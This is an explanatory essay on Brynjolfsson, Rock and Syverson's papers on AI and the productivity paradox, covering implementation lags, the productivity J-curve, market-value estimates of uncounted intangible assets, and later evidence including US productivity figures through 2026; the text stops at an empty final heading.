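# Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on AI, the productivity paradox and the J-curve

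## Why did the authors expect AI's gains to arrive late?

A productivity paradox is a period in which technology advances quickly while measured productivity grows slowly. The classic example dates from 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* Thirty years later, artificial intelligence seemed to pose the same puzzle. Computers were matching people at recognising images and speech, and technology shares were soaring, but productivity growth in the rich countries had roughly halved.

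Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, argued that AI's great promise and poor productivity statistics can easily coincide, because important technologies take years, sometimes decades, to raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson then directed the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Daniel Rock was a doctoral student at MIT, and Chad Syverson was a professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Their working paper came out in November 2017, and a lightly revised version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), became a chapter of the book *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

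The authors released a second paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*, in October 2018, revised it in 2020 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in January 2021. It models a separate problem that the first paper had already sketched. Firms build up assets that official statistics leave out, which makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. The first paper's main claim is that most of the gains from AI had yet to arrive.

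### The slowdown

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and capital produce more than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't account for. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and labour earns two-thirds of national income and capital one-third. Labour productivity grows by about 2%. The growth in labour and capital adds two-thirds of 1% plus one-third of 4%, or 2%, to output. The remaining 1% is TFP growth, also known as the Solow residual. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". It may reflect better technology, better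 management or errors in the data.

US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the faster rate and in 54 at the slower one. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other economies for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had figures, with the average falling from 2.3% to 1.1%. The financial crisis does not account for this, because 28 of the 30 countries still showed a slowdown when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009. Five years later, in workshop slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) found slower growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

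Some economists thought slow growth was the new normal. Robert Gordon had argued that the burst of growth from 1995 to 2004 was a one-off. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, cut its ten-year forecast for labour productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5% a year. Over ten years, that cut implies a loss equivalent to almost $600 billion of output in 2017.

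### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the productivity paradox is that the optimists were wrong. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, passenger jets no longer fly faster than sound, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge these disappointments, but reply that investors and researchers were putting money and time into AI, and that even a few existing applications, once widespread, would add noticeably to productivity. Investors have backed plenty of failures, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. The case against this explanation therefore depends mostly on the authors' estimates for particular applications, above all driving and call centres.

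Four studies with different data and methods, one of them Syverson's own, found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the productivity slowdown. The mismeasurement hypothesis is that the gains had already arrived but the statistics missed them, because people spend hours on smartphones, social networks and downloaded media that cost them little, and gross domestic product (GDP) largely counts what people pay for. Statistics missed some of the benefit of new goods in earlier eras too, so the missing part must have grown a lot to explain a slowdown. This hypothesis mainly concerns benefits to consumers, while the J-curve concerns investment by firms, so the authors could doubt that uncounted consumer benefits explain the slowdown and still model uncounted investment.

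A less familiar possibility is that a few firms capture the gains and that firms waste resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were automated trading and targeting online advertisements, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms had also widened, and a small number of "superstar" firms were taking market share. This evidence is consistent with the explanation, but an unequal division of the gains does not by itself reduce their total, and the evidence does not show that the waste was close to large enough to cancel them.

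Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson preferred a fourth explanation, implementation lags, because it allows both the optimism about AI and the poor productivity numbers to be correct. Firms need time to buy enough of a new technology to affect national totals, and to develop and install what makes it useful, such as new processes, skills and business models. Investors consider what the technology will eventually produce, while statisticians measure what the economy has already produced, and the two can differ in a period of rapid change. The authors claimed only that lags were probably the biggest contributor to the paradox.

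Productivity growth would stay low for many years under either this explanation or false hopes. Only a later acceleration could distinguish them, and someone writing during the slow period cannot observe one, so the argument has to rely on history.

### The historical evidence

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general purpose technology as one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines. Later they powered factories, ships and railways, and railway schedules created the need for standard time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put machine learning in the same class. Many tasks involve prediction, from steering a car to diagnosing a disease. The systems improve as data accumulate, and better machine vision makes other inventions feasible, such as factory robots.

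Electricity is the best-known case of delay. At least half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. Early adopters mainly saved money on power. The larger gain came when managers replaced a factory's central power source with a separate motor for each machine, which let them arrange the machines to suit the flow of work and run effective assembly lines. This approach seems obvious now, but it took as long as thirty years to spread.

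Computers also spread slowly. They reached their long-run share of American business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. In the late 1970s their share was half that. Solow made his remark just as computers were becoming common.

Returns can be slow even after firms adopt a technology. The chapter's best evidence for this is a 2003 study of firms by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who compared changes in computer investment with changes in productivity over one year and over longer spans. The benefit was small over one year, grew as the span lengthened, and peaked at about seven years. They attributed this pattern to the reorganisation that computers require. Firms that install large planning systems do typically spend several times as much on redesigning processes and training staff as on hardware and software. But the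 finding is a correlation, and firms that keep investing successfully over seven years may be better run in other ways.

Online retail grew slowly even though its rise was widely expected. In 1999, during the dot-com boom, it made up 0.2% of US retail sales, and some two decades later it was only approaching 10%. In the meantime, the biggest change in American retailing was the spread of warehouse stores and supercentres. Online retail took time to grow because sellers had to build a distribution network and shoppers had to learn new habits. Established firms are often bad at this kind of change because their skills and internal incentives suit the old way of working.

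All of these technologies eventually succeeded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not assemble a sample of technologies that started slowly and stayed small, so their cases show that a large effect can follow a long delay, but not how often a slow start leads to one.

They also overlay US labour productivity since 1970 on a chart of productivity from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and the internal combustion engine were spreading.

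| Phase | Electricity and engines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1890 to 1915 | 1970 to 1995 |
| Acceleration | 1915 to 1924 | 1995 to 2004 |
| Slowdown | 1924 to 1932 | after 2004 |
| Second acceleration | 1933 to 1940, at 2.7% a year | none by 2016 |

The resemblance is striking, but two cases can prove very little. The authors lined the series up at 1915 and 1995, the years in which growth picked up, so they match at that point by construction. The second acceleration of the older series began at the bottom of the Great Depression, so it is hard to know how much of it to credit to electricity. The timing had also already diverged. The interwar slowdown lasted about eight years and ends in 2012 when shifted forward by eighty years, as in the chart, but the modern slowdown was still under way in 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude only that a slump can give way to faster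 growth and that the gains from a general purpose technology can come in more than one wave, which one example is enough to show.

### Does one slow decade predict another?

A pessimist might answer that, whatever happened in the 1930s, the natural forecast after a slow decade is another slow decade. The authors tested this on US data from 1948 to 2016. They took average labour productivity growth over each ten-year period and used it to predict average growth over the following ten years. In percent per year, the fitted line is:

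next decade's growth = 1.949 + 0.086 × previous decade's growth

The previous decade's growth rate makes almost no difference to the line's prediction, which is 2.06% after a decade at 1.3% and 2.19% after a decade at 2.8%. The line accounts for less than 1% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.009). Its coefficient of 0.086 has a standard error of 0.177, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Regressions with TFP give similar results.

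The 50 observations are averages over overlapping ten-year periods. If one period runs from 1950 to 1959, the next runs from 1951 to 1960, so the two share nine years. The data contain only six full decades that do not overlap, and therefore five pairs of adjacent ones. That is far less information than 50 independent observations would provide, and a standard error that allows for too little of the overlap will be too small.

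When Brynjolfsson and colleagues group the errors by decade, or let them be correlated across ten years, the standard error rises to about 0.28. A conventional 95% range for the coefficient then runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with substantial persistence. At 0.6, if productivity growth were one percentage point slower than usual in one decade, we would expect it to be 0.6 points slower than usual in the next.

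So the regression gives no good evidence that slow growth persists, or that it doesn't. *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*, a short version for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, states that the slowdown "says nothing about future productivity growth", but five pairs of decades are too few to support so strong a statement. The regression also does not account for AI, so a forecaster who trusted it would expect growth of about 2% regardless of which technologies were available.

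### Drivers and call centres, then and now

The authors argued that AI in particular could raise productivity growth, and used autonomous vehicles as an example. In 2016 about 3.5 million people drove vehicles for private employers in the United States, out of 122 million private-sector workers outside farming. If autonomous vehicles allowed 1.5 million drivers to do the same work, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had produced, and labour productivity would rise by 1.7% (122/120). Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points to annual growth.

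Call centres employed about 2.2 million people. Most calls are variants of a few basic questions, and the authors thought software could plausibly handle 60 to 70% of them. If call centres produced the same output with 60% fewer workers, 1.3 million jobs would go and productivity across the economy would rise by about 1%, or 0.1 points a year over a decade.

Together the two applications add just under 0.3 percentage points a year. The gap between the fast decade and the slow one was 1.5 points, so closing it would take more than five such pairs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited an estimate by James Manyika and colleagues that existing technology could automate about 45% of the activities Americans are paid to do. They expected further inventions, such as a shift from owning cars to summoning them, to have larger effects than automating driving and call centres, but those effects are much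 harder to quantify. The estimates for the two applications also leave out the workers the new systems require. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that in the early years developing and building autonomous vehicles may take more labour than it saves.

Driverless cars are now a working business. In 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was covering 25,000 autonomous miles a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, this is the work of about 6,000 drivers, far short of the two million the scenario requires.

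The obstacles facing driverless cars look like those one would expect from the lag argument. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into an area closed for construction, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Remote staff still step in when the cars run into trouble.

Official job counts also show no sign that driving jobs have fallen by more than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of motor vehicle operators at 4.37 million in May 2025. That count includes public employers, so it does not show that driving jobs have grown since 2016. About 70% of these operators drive trucks. Only about 290,000 drive taxis, shuttles or chauffeured cars, although the survey omits the self-employed and hence many ride-hailing drivers. Even if robotaxis took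 over all of that work, the scenario would still require driverless trucks.

The official category nearest to call-centre workers is customer service representatives, of whom there were 2.6 million. The match is loose because many of them work outside call centres, but again the figures show nothing close to a 60% cut. The survey pools responses from November 2022 to May 2025, so it would only partly capture a sharp recent drop. With these newer figures, a total of 155.5 million jobs and the same proportional cuts, the direct gain would be 1.6% from drivers and 1.0% from customer service. Nearly all of the direct gain the authors described was still to come in 2025.

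The lag argument explains the call-centre jobs less easily. Unlike driverless trucks, software that answers routine questions doesn't need new vehicles or permission to use the roads, and firms have been able to buy capable versions for several years. Firms may still be reorganising around it, the 60% figure may have been too high, or cheaper service may have led customers to ask for more of it.

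## How can a useful new technology make productivity look worse?

Imagine a firm whose 100 employees make goods worth $10 million a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign how the firm handles orders, so that it can get more out of its software. Output falls to $9 million, but the firm still pays for the same number of hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. Statisticians count the ten employees' hours but not the better process they produced, which will last for years. If that process is worth the $1 million of goods the firm gave up for it, the firm produced $10 million of value, as before.

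The next year all 100 employees go back to making goods, and the new process raises output to $10.15 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 13%, to 1.5% above its starting point. The extra $150,000 a year is the return on an additional input, a $1 million asset that appears in no official record. The firm is no better at turning inputs into output, but the 1.5% gain looks like a rise in TFP because hours and recorded equipment are the same as at the beginning.

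The productivity J-curve is a pattern in which an economy's measured productivity growth is too low, then too high, then about right again. The economist Larry Summers suggested the analogy with an older J-curve in trade. When a currency falls, the country's trade balance first worsens because imports cost more, then improves as people buy fewer of them.

Official statistics count software and research and development (R&D) as investment, but they mostly leave out the training, data and new ways of working that make this spending useful.

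### Late gains and uncounted gains

An implementation lag is a real delay, so statisticians are right to record no gain until it ends. The J-curve arises because statisticians omit something valuable that firms are producing all along. The two usually occur together because redesigning work is slow and hard to measure. If statisticians could count every asset that firms build, the J-curve would disappear, but the delay would remain.

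Firms build the assets behind the J-curve, such as better processes, to sell more or spend less. If they succeed, the gain eventually appears in measured output. By contrast, the benefit people get from the free digital goods discussed earlier, such as a map on their phone, may never turn into measured output, so nothing later offsets the omission.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used autonomous vehicles to illustrate the early phase. Companies invested more than $80 billion in them between 2014 and 2017, while consumers had hardly begun to use them. If all of that money had paid for labour, it would have lowered measured US labour productivity by about 0.1% a year for three years.

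### The formula and a toy economy

The first paper expresses the error in one line:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK/Y) × g_K − (zI/Y) × g_I

Here Y is measured output. K is the stock of uncounted assets, r is what one unit of that stock earns in a year, and g_K is the stock's growth rate. I is the year's net investment in uncounted assets, z is the price of one unit of it, and g_I is its growth rate. The first term is output growth that statisticians mistake for productivity growth because it comes from uncounted assets. The second is output growth they miss because it takes the form of uncounted assets.

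The growth of investment matters because TFP growth is the change in productivity from one year to the next. A firm that keeps ten people on redesign every year makes fewer goods than it could, but the shortfall stays the same, so it doesn't affect growth. The shortfall reduces measured growth only when it gets bigger.

The chapter illustrates the formula with a toy economy in which r is 0.12, z is 0.3 and measured output starts at 10,000 and grows by 5% a year. In year 1 measured output is 10,500, uncounted investment rises 1,400%, from 1 unit to 15, and the uncounted stock rises 150%, from 10 units to 25. The first term is (0.12 × 25 / 10,500) × 150%, or 0.04%. The second is (0.3 × 15 / 10,500) × 1,400%, or 0.60%. Measured TFP growth is therefore 0.56 percentage points too low.

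| Year | Uncounted investment | Uncounted stock | Error in TFP growth, using same-year levels (points) | Error using previous-year levels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 160 | 265 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 250 | 735 | +0.28 | +0.17 |
| 6 | 220 | 955 | +0.32 | +0.28 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,195 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,275 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

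By year 3 the stock is large enough for the two terms to cancel. From year 6 investment is falling, so both terms push the error up. In year 12 the stock stops growing, and the error in growth is zero. The level of measured TFP remains slightly too high because the uncounted stock still yields 153 units a year (0.12 × 1,275), almost 0.9% of output.

The last column shows that the depth of the dip depends heavily on which levels the growth rates are multiplied by. The formula is accurate for small changes, but not for growth of 1,400%. Using the previous year's levels instead shrinks the deepest error from −0.58 to −0.09, though the later overstatement hardly changes. The toy economy therefore shows why the error changes sign, but not how large the early understatement would be in practice.

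### What the second paper adds

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built this idea into a fuller model in the second paper. The model includes uncounted assets twice, as output when firms build them and as an input when firms use them. Total output is measured output plus uncounted investment.

The model also corrects a problem in the usual calculation of TFP. Statisticians observe wages and often assume that the rest of national income is the return on measured capital. If firms also own uncounted assets, that remainder is the wrong weight for measured capital. Once the model accounts for this, the error in TFP depends on how fast uncounted assets grow relative to measured capital.

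The authors then assume that the stock of uncounted assets grows at the same rate as measured capital, which gives a formula they can apply to data:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g_I − g_K)

Here η (eta) is uncounted investment as a share of total output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is now the growth rate of capital. Suppose η is 5%, measured TFP grows by 1%, uncounted investment by 8% and capital by 3%. True TFP growth is then 95% of the measured 1%, plus 5% of the 5-point gap between growth in uncounted investment and growth in capital, which comes to 1.2%. If growth in uncounted investment slows to 3%, the gap disappears and true TFP growth is 0.95%, slightly less than the measured rate. Measured growth is too low only when uncounted investment grows faster than capital by more than the measured rate of TFP growth.

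The assumption that measured and uncounted capital grow at the same rate fits a new technology poorly. In the toy economy, the uncounted stock more than doubles in each of the first three years, which ordinary capital never does. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson reply that firms have to build the two kinds of capital together, and that uncounted capital isn't new, since factory owners redesigned their plants around electric motors a century ago. But if uncounted capital does grow faster, the formula overstates true TFP growth.

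### Inferring uncounted assets from share prices

To use the formula, the authors need to know how much firms invest in unrecorded assets, which they infer from the stock market. If investors will pay $20 million for a firm whose recorded assets would cost $10 million to replace, the firm presumably owns something else of value. Economists call the ratio of market value to replacement cost Tobin's q.

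For each kind of capital, the authors estimate an "intangible multiplier", the market value associated with one dollar of measured capital. A multiplier of 1 implies no uncounted assets, and a multiplier of 3 implies $2 of uncounted assets for every dollar of measured capital.

For R&D they estimated the multiplier themselves, using about 267,000 annual observations of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. They regressed each company's market value on its total assets and its accumulated R&D spending. A dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly one dollar of market value, as expected if investors price ordinary assets correctly. A dollar of R&D was associated with between $1.51 and $2.84, depending on the controls. They describe all six estimates as significantly greater than one, but the lowest has a standard error of 0.28, so it is only 1.8 standard errors above one, just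 short of the conventional threshold for significance.

The lower estimates come from regressions that also include companies' accumulated spending on sales, administration and other overheads. The authors treat that spending as a rough measure of "organizational" capital, so it may reflect some of the same hidden assets.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no comparable company data on computer hardware and software, so they used a multiplier of 10 for both, rounded down from an earlier estimate. Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had estimated in 2002 that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. A multiplier of 10 implies that firms build $9 of uncounted assets for every dollar they invest in software. If software investment were 1% of GDP, the accompanying uncounted investment would be 9% of GDP.

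### The US estimates

| Type of capital | Multiplier | Adjustment to the level of TFP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | estimated for each year | −1.6% | end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | 10, from earlier research | +3.2% | end of 2016 |
| Software | 10, from earlier research | +12.4% | start of 2017 |

These figures come from the January 2020 revision. Each adjustment to the level adds up the errors in measured growth since the 1960s, so a 12.4% adjustment is consistent with quite small errors in most years.

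R&D makes little difference to measured productivity growth, even though it creates large hidden assets. Companies have invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the unmeasured output and the unmeasured input almost cancel out.

Hardware is further along its J-curve than software. Measured TFP growth was too low during the investment boom of the 1990s. Hardware investment then slowed, and by the end of the data measured growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year too high. Syverson's 2022 slides give a slightly larger adjustment to the level of TFP, 3.7%.

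Software dominates the results because firms have kept increasing their investment in it faster than in other capital. At the end of the 1990s, measured productivity growth was too low by up to 1.25 percentage points a year. The error shrank to nearly zero in 2010, then grew to 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

The combined adjustment at the end of 2017 is 15.9% in both the 2020 revision and the abstract of the article that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson published in 2021. The abstract attributes it to hardware and software, which fits the separate estimates of 3.2% and 12.4%, since these compound to 16.0%. The revision describes the figure as also including R&D, but that would bring the total nearer to 14%.

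### The slowdown after 2004

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tested whether uncounted assets explain at least part of the productivity slowdown and found the opposite.

| TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
| Adjusted for uncounted assets | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 |

The adjustment raises growth by 0.57 points in the first period and 0.31 in the second, so the slowdown gets deeper. Syverson points out in his slides that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it changes in the right direction at the right time. Here it changed in the wrong direction because uncounted investment had grown so fast in the late 1990s.

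If measured TFP had kept growing at its earlier rate, US GDP would have been about $3.5 trillion higher at the end of 2017 with the same labour and capital. Other data give no sign of a late surge in uncounted assets that could explain this gap. *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* (van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, 2024) found that across nine EU countries, the United Kingdom and the United States, the real stock of intangible assets grew somewhat more slowly from 2011 to 2019 than before the financial crisis, even though investment in them kept rising as a share of GDP.

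The estimates do little to explain Solow's original paradox either. The authors date the start of software's J-curve to the 1990s, but Solow made his remark in 1987. Their figures imply that the accumulated adjustment was only about 5% at the end of 1994, after more than thirty years. The understatement was greatest during the late-1990s boom, when measured productivity was growing quickly and there was no paradox to explain.

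The model shows that uncounted investment can produce a productivity paradox, but the authors' estimates suggest that it did not produce the one after 2004. For that period, their case for optimism has to rest on a real delay in the technology's benefits. The estimates do imply that the level of productivity is higher than the official figures show, and that American firms have built trillions of dollars' worth of uncounted assets.

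### Problems with the market-value method

All of these adjustments depend on the multipliers, which are estimated from share prices. The authors assume that investors price firms correctly on average, but the estimated R&D multiplier varies substantially from year to year. Companies' know-how presumably changes more slowly, so some of the variation probably comes from interest rates or investors' moods. Random errors in prices would average out over five decades, but a multiplier estimated during a bubble in technology shares that lasted several years would be too high.

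Monopoly profits are harder to account for. A firm's market value reflects all the profits investors expect, whatever their source. The model assumes perfect competition, which rules out monopoly profits. Any value above the cost of recorded assets therefore has to be a hidden asset or the cost of installing new capital, which the authors also treat as a kind of asset. But the first paper cited concerns that market power was causing large losses. If the firms that spend most on software also have the most market power, part of the $10 is monopoly profit.

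There is some evidence for the authors' interpretation. The 2002 study found that firms which combined computers with certain organisational practices had disproportionately high market values compared with firms that had only one or the other. We would expect this if the hidden asset is a reorganised firm. But the finding doesn't show how much of the $10 comes from the reorganisation, and well-managed firms may simply be better at both computing and organisation.

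The R&D regressions show that such differences between firms can matter. Without controls, a dollar of R&D is associated with $1.73 of market value beyond its cost. Controlling for lasting differences between companies and for the year reduces this by a third, to $1.16. The authors could not run the same check on software and hardware, which account for all of the upward adjustment.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also apply the multiplier of 10 to every year, although they let the R&D multiplier vary. The true multiplier may have changed, because a firm installing its first computer system may have to reorganise everything, while one replacing an old program may need only an afternoon of training. If the multiplier has fallen over time, the adjustment for recent years is too large. If it has risen, the adjustment is too small, and they acknowledge that uncounted assets could then explain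 some of the slowdown. To explain all of it, the multiplier would have to have risen enough to make measured growth after 2004 too low by 1.8 points a year, nearly six times the estimate of 0.31.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson respond to doubts about the multiplier mainly by repeating the calculations with values of 5, 3 and 2, so that readers can choose. They report that the gap for software is still "notable and growing" at the lower values, but it is much smaller. The adjustment shrinks roughly in line with the amount of uncounted investment, so the 12.4% adjustment would fall to about 6% with a multiplier of 5, 3% with a multiplier of 3 and 1.5% with a multiplier of 2. The finding on the slowdown depends less on the multiplier, because a lower constant value shrinks the adjustment in both periods and still leaves the earlier adjustment larger.

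Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) took the obvious next step and estimated the software multiplier directly, using the market values of listed firms. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, took another approach that does not rely on share prices. Because firms spend on intangibles in bursts, the researchers could track how measured productivity changed around each burst. They found that standard methods understate TFP by about 3% over seven years, with the largest errors at small and young firms.

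## Do later studies and the AI years fit the J-curve?

Productivity growth slowed in nearly every rich country after 2004. If uncounted investment explains much of the slowdown, official figures should be too low in most of these countries. In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues tested this for France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They regressed the market value of listed firms from 2006 to 2020 on the firms' buildings, machinery, R&D and software. A second version added "organizational capital", estimated from overhead spending. As in the American paper, they took a coefficient above one as evidence of uncounted assets and corrected TFP growth accordingly.

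The correction is large only for the United States. Measured TFP growth there was too low in almost every year. The error reached 1.4 percentage points when correcting for software alone, and was 1.6 points in 2019 when correcting for all three intangibles. The error from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Britain and Germany, and the combined error was close to zero in Japan. Britain did show a J-curve for organisational capital, with measured growth too low by up to 0.8 points and then too high after 2018.

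These results make uncounted investment a poor explanation for a slowdown across the OECD. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had already found that it did not explain the American slowdown. By their figures, 1.8 points a year would have to be missing after 2004 to explain it, which is more than even the American peak of 1.6 points. Gains in other countries may yet come, but the study gives little reason to expect them soon. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that firms in continental Europe and Japan rely on American software and have avoided expensive reorganisation. If so, they have built few of the assets that would produce gains later.

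The software data are weak. Bounfour and colleagues mostly estimated each firm's software by multiplying its total assets by the average share of software in its industry, so they could barely distinguish a firm that had invested heavily from a rival that hadn't. When a country's coefficient was not significantly above one, they replaced it with the coefficient for all five countries together. That makes the countries look more alike, so it can't be why the United States stands out.

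### Evidence from inside firms

Bijnens and colleagues did find a J-curve in continental Europe. They used records of transactions between Belgian firms to measure spending on software, R&D, design, training and organisation. Accountants often treat such purchases as inputs used up at once, like electricity, so a firm that spends heavily on them appears to need more inputs for the same output. As a result, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) was understated by 3% over seven years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is large compared with average measured TFP growth of 1%.

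The Belgian and five-country results are compatible. Listed firms tend to be large and established, while the Belgian errors were greatest at small, young firms with little physical capital. Errors at individual firms can also cancel out in national figures. If a similar number of firms begin a burst of spending every year, some are in the dip while others are past it, so a national J-curve requires uncounted investment to rise across the economy.

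Neither study isolates AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for American manufacturing before generative AI arrived. Brynjolfsson is one of its four authors, so it is not an independent test of his theory. The four worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys for 2017 and 2021. The 2021 survey was compulsory and covered about 28,500 plants, 22.8% of which used AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

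Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. In 2021, a plant with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controls for management, other technology and many other factors. Tracking the same firms from 2012 to 2017 showed a loss of around 2%.

A third method gave a productivity loss of about 44%. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the loss, so the researchers needed a reason for adopting that was unrelated to how well a plant was run. They used managers' answers on whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back, and assumed that such expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The 44% applies to plants whose decision depended on having that expertise, which were about 3% of the sample and much less likely than average to be highly digitised. The assumption is also hard to verify, so the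 sign of the effect is better established than its size.

Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster over that period. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over the four years, while the sector shrank by 1.5%. At younger plants, a standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2% more growth in labour productivity. But this comparison leaves out firms that failed, and a firm can grow quickly after a loss without recovering fully. McElheran and colleagues could not establish whether or when the gains outweighed the losses.

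Plants at least 25 years old suffered most of the damage. About half of their TFP loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as making sure shop-floor workers knew the production targets. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less. Adopters also accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. The researchers concluded that the early losses mainly reflected real disruption, not mismeasurement.

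That conclusion better supports the claim that gains arrive late than the claim that they go uncounted. A plant that abandons a good management routine destroys an uncounted asset, but the resulting fall in its output is a real loss.

### How much hidden AI investment would it take?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson roughly estimated that $107 billion of uncounted AI investment would account for a shortfall of 0.55 percentage points in US productivity growth in 2017. Measured AI investment was between $26 billion and $39 billion, so firms would have needed to build $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted assets for every measured dollar. That ratio looks plausible because it is well below the $9 the authors assumed for software.

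However, uncounted AI investment could hardly explain a decade of weak growth, because a constant $107 billion a year, or about 0.55% of GDP, would lower measured growth only in the first year. To lower it by 0.55 points a year for seven years, uncounted investment would have to rise by 0.55% of GDP every year, reaching nearly 4% of GDP. In an economy the size of America's in 2017, that is about $750 billion a year, or 19 to 29 times measured AI investment at the time. Even that would be too little, because assets built in the early years would start to raise measured output before the seven years ended.

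AI investment is now far larger, but much of it goes on data centres, which statisticians count. A new building or a server made in America enters GDP as investment in the year it is produced. An imported chip is added as investment and subtracted as an import, so GDP correctly stays unchanged, because the chip was not made in America. GDP misses no output in either case, so neither creates a J-curve. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imports.

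A J-curve would come from the uncounted work that goes with this equipment, especially at the firms that use AI. We can't tell from spending on data centres whether a bank, for example, is redesigning its work around AI, which might take years, or just buying subscriptions for its staff.

### US productivity since 2023

| Period | Growth in labour productivity | Growth in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
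| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | no figure yet |

The labour productivity figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the latest figure comes from its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The TFP figures come from the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and, for the earlier years, from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

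Labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That is a clear improvement, but 2.2% is also the average since 1947.

Quarterly figures are much less reliable. The bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Within three weeks it cut this to 1.8% and lowered growth for the whole year from 2.2% to 2.1%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Beats Forecasts in Q4* gives a later fourth-quarter figure of 1.6% and a first estimate of 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the bureau raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% and put the third quarter at 3.6%.

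The slowdown in TFP matters more for the J-curve. In the harvest phase, when uncounted assets are yielding returns, the extra output should appear as TFP. Labour productivity was first reported to have grown 2.2% in 2025. The official growth rates for output, hours, capital and labour imply that only 0.8 points of that came from TFP, with roughly 0.9 from more capital per hour and 0.4 from a shift towards more skilled or experienced workers.

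### Has the harvest begun?

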